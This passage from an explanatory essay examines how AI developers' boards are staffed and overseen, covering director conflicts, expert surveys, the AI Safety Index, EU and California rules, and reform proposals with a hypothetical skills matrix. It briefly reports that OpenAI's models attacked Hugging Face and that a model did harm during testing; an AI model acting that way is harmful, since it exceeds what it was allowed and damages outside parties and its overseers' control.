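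Directors can't sell a family tie, and they may find it awkward to judge how much a relative influences them. An independent director or outside lawyer should decide what to do, and review the decision whenever the relative changes jobs. If a director's sister works in a rival's accounts department, it is probably enough for the director to disclose this and stay out of decisions about that rival. If the director's husband runs the rival's research, the couple would have to keep their most important work secret from each other for years, so the director should leave the board.

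## Expert surveys, official rules and published proposals

Specialists and governments have said much more about how AI companies should organise their oversight than about who should do it. They mostly want committees, audits and safe ways for employees to report concerns. A few writers have described the directors they would appoint, but their lists have little in common.

### What specialists agreed on in 2023

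Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed specialists in spring 2023, about six months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. They sent 92 people a list of 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and asked how far they agreed. Fifty-one replied, about half of whom worked at developers. Four of the statements bear on boards:

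| Developers should have | Answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent board committee that oversees risk management | 37 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| An internal audit team that is independent of senior managers and reports to the board | 51 | 86% | 6% | 0% |
| Rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees | 38 | 82% | 5% | 5% |
| Outside audits of how the company is governed | 37 | 86% | 3% | 5% |

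Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was high because the statements were abstract. Respondents could favour a risk committee, for example, without agreeing on who would sit on it or what it could stop.

The survey included no statement about what directors should know. When respondents could add their own ideas, one wanted an independent board with technical expertise in AI safety and a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. The others may well have agreed, but the survey didn't measure this.

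The survey is still useful as history. In 2023 it found no public sign that any leading developer had a board risk committee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta have all since set up something similar, so the debate is now about who should sit on these committees and how much power they need.

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent a survey of 35 questions to nine AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered testing, the companies' own use of their models, and safety policies and teams.

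### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Future of Life Institute used the answers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

An A means "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", and an F means the company has no credible system of accountability. Reviewers considered four things:

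- whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit;
- how much of its whistleblowing policy is public;
- how good that policy is, judged on 29 points;
- whether employees can safely raise concerns in practice.

They could weight these four however they liked. Three are about whistleblowing, so a company could replace its whole board without much effect on its grade. Whistleblowing deserves attention, since OpenAI's directors learned a lot in 2023 once executives came to them directly, but the grade is a poor guide to whether directors would understand what a whistleblower told them.

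Some of the evidence was also old. The reviewers' notes on Anthropic's structure came from the summer 2025 edition and described a trust with five members. They don't cover the founders' special voting share, which Anthropic proposed later. OpenAI received its grade before it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

Another part of the index is more informative about boards. The Future of Life Institute went through each company's published safety policy to find out who approves a release:

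| Company | Who approves a release | What the policy says about the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the executive responsible for the safety policy | The board and the trust receive the risk report, and in one situation both must approve it |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | The Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision |
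| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | It names no board committee |
| Meta | The chief AI officer | The board oversees compliance, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Nobody named | It names no oversight body |

Anthropic's exception applies when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. The chief executive then can't approve the risk report without the board and the trust. This may be the power to stop decisions that the press has said the trust has. The safeguard is sensible because a company in a race will be tempted by that argument. But the trustees would have to judge how dangerous several companies' models are, and none of the four serving in October is known mainly for work on AI safety.

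The index's main recommendations include ending OpenAI leaders' power to overrule their internal safety group and making clear who at Google can halt a release against executives' wishes. None of them concerns who sits on a board.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also says the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

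Measure 8.1 of the code is the one that affects boards most. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company that signs must:

- give a board committee, or a suitable independent body, the job of overseeing how it manages the most serious risks;
- make at least one member of its top management body responsible for supporting and monitoring that work;
- appoint someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the system is adequate.

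Under Measure 8.2, these people also need enough staff, money, computing power and information. That would help part-time directors who have no staff of their own. But signing doesn't guarantee that a company has visibly done all this. Google's safety policy describes no internal or outside audit, though Google may have arrangements the policy doesn't mention.

The measures don't specify what committee members should know, who should choose them or which outside interests would disqualify them, so a company could apparently comply with a committee of three people who have no expertise in AI. American law is stricter about large banks, whose risk committees must include an experienced risk expert.

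California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves even more to the company. As CalMatters' summary explains, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to "instituting internal governance practices" and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A company could write that its chief executive decides after hearing from the safety team, and it would then only have to do so. Brookings correctly lists "internal governance systems" among the law's requirements, but that description makes the law sound more demanding than it is. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law matched ten principles of good AI governance only partially or vaguely.

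SB 53 does more to get information to directors. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A rule like this could have helped at Boeing, where directors allegedly had no system for hearing employees' safety complaints. But AI incidents can unfold in much less than a quarter. In July 2026, 17 days passed between the crash of OpenAI's internal server and the company's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

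New York and Illinois have copied the wording on internal governance. Illinois also requires an independent outside auditor to check each year whether the company has complied with the law. None of these provisions sets qualifications for directors.

### Proposals for different directors

Fan and Nguyen propose changing state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI developers or other companies. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers accountable for the results, but would not have the power to block a release. Fan and Nguyen admit that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

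This would prevent what happened at OpenAI in early 2024, when a rebuilt board had no specialist in AI safety. However, whoever elects the board today would still choose the three experts. A founder with most of the votes could pick the three who worried least, and they would still count under the law. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates. That would make the search easier, but the association lobbies for investors, so it is an odd choice to list people who may have to slow those investors' companies down.

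Finding enough such directors is also a problem. The six companies compared earlier would need 18 to have three each, and their boards now have none.

In an article in The Information after Altman's return to OpenAI, technology entrepreneur Tom Chavez recommended a neuroscientist, a philosopher of mind, a data ethicist, a political strategist and a computer scientist who also knows other fields for OpenAI's board. The existing directors would have appointed them, because the nonprofit's board filled its own seats.

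Chavez's list would be most useful for preventing a board from treating every question as one of engineering or business. For example, Anthropic says in its published account of how it wants its Claude models to behave that their moral status is "deeply uncertain". A philosopher of mind could help directors decide how the company should respond. But boards vote on few such questions, and an adviser could help with them without taking up a seat. A more serious weakness is that the list doesn't require any of the five directors to have assessed a dangerous technology.

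Chavez also blamed the crisis on a board that wasn't aligned with the objectives of managers and investors. But directors who are supposed to stop a reckless launch will sometimes have to oppose both groups.

### Proposals for new powers and public appointments

Some reforms would change what directors can do or find out, without changing how directors are chosen. One example is a board committee with the power to stop releases, like OpenAI's. The board, or whoever appoints the board, chooses the committee's members. The committee can prevent a chief executive from launching a model over specialists' objections. Its main weakness is that a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it, as an OpenAI model did during testing. The committee therefore also needs authority over training and someone to warn it early.

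Internal auditors who report to the board could do part of that job. The directors would appoint the head of audit and would not need to add anyone to the board. They would also depend less on the chief executive for information, and that dependence was a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI before November 2023. But auditors are better at checking whether staff followed a procedure than whether the procedure was any good. In its policy, Anthropic promises a review by outsiders about once a year that will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company can run every test its policy lists and still miss a danger because the tests are too easy, so the board needs at least one director who knows what else to ask for.

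A more radical idea is to let a government appoint some of the directors. They could represent people who are harmed by AI but are neither shareholders nor customers of the company. When the US Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the 15 directors. Presidents could also appoint five of the 18 directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, but George W. Bush stopped doing so in 2004, four years before the government had to rescue the company.

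A government's own interests are a bigger worry than empty seats, since it may be both the company's customer and its regulator. The Future of Life Institute recounts that early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A director appointed by the same administration would have had a serious conflict of interest in that decision. Congress could reduce the problem by having a scientific academy make the appointments for long, fixed terms, though the academy's choices might be no more representative of the public than the company's.

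### One board, filled in two ways

A skills matrix is a table of what each director knows, which boards use to find gaps. It is more useful with a column for outside ties. The one below is for an invented Nasdaq-listed AI developer with nine directors. Four directors will stay, and the other five seats are open. "Yes" means the director could question a specialist in the subject without help.

| Director | Technical | Safety | Policy | Customer | Finance | Outside tie |
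|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Already on the board** | | | | | | |
| Chief executive | Yes | | | | | Runs the company |
| Former finance chief of an airline | | | | | Yes | None |
| Head of a hospital group | | | | Yes | | The hospitals buy the company's models |
| Venture capitalist | | | | | Yes | Owns stakes in other AI start-ups |
| **Added under Fan and Nguyen's proposal** | | | | | | |
| Professor of AI safety | Yes | Yes | | | | A rival developer funds her laboratory |
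| Former safety researcher at that rival | Yes | Yes | | | | Still owns shares in it |
| Founder of a model-testing firm | Yes | Yes | | | | The firm sells tests to developers |
| Two seats left to shareholders | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| **Added under Chavez's proposal** | | | | | | |
| Data ethicist | | | | | | None |
| Philosopher of mind | | | | | | None |
| Neuroscientist | | | | | | None |
| Interdisciplinary computer scientist | Yes | | | | | Advises the company's cloud supplier |
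| Political strategist | | | Yes | | | Works for a senator who is drafting an AI bill |

Fan and Nguyen's version has plenty of people who can judge a disputed test result, but it lacks policy expertise. Shareholders could use one of the two remaining seats to add it, but they might not. If a defence ministry asked the company to lift its restrictions, the board could easily have nobody who had dealt with such a ministry.

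The three experts' ties are a bigger problem. Suppose the company considers a joint testing programme with the rival. The professor depends on the rival for money, the former employee owns part of it, and the founder's firm would bid for the work. All three would have to stay out of the decision, leaving the board to decide an important safety question without any of its safety specialists.

The founder might not qualify for the committee. If her firm gets $1 million of its $10 million revenue from the developer, that is 10%, twice the share Nasdaq's test allows. Giving up the contract wouldn't make her eligible right away, because the test also covers the previous three years.

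Chavez's directors have fewer awkward ties, but most know less about what the company does. Nobody on this board specialises in safety, and only the computer scientist could check the chief executive's account of a test. The computer scientist would have to leave when the board discussed the company's contract with the cloud supplier, and the chief executive would then be the only person in the room with technical knowledge. The strategist could advise on the defence ministry's request, but should stay out of any decision on whether the company supports the senator's bill.

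A better board would draw on both lists. It could keep the professor and the former researcher, if the researcher sold the shares, and replace the founder with someone who had managed safety at a nuclear plant or a high-security laboratory. The two open seats could go to a former defence official and to Chavez's computer scientist, if she stopped advising the cloud supplier. The philosopher, the neuroscientist and the ethicist could form an advisory panel that meets the board a few times a year. Even then, if all nine directors voted, the three safety directors would need two more votes to block a launch, unless the board gave their committee the power to stop it.
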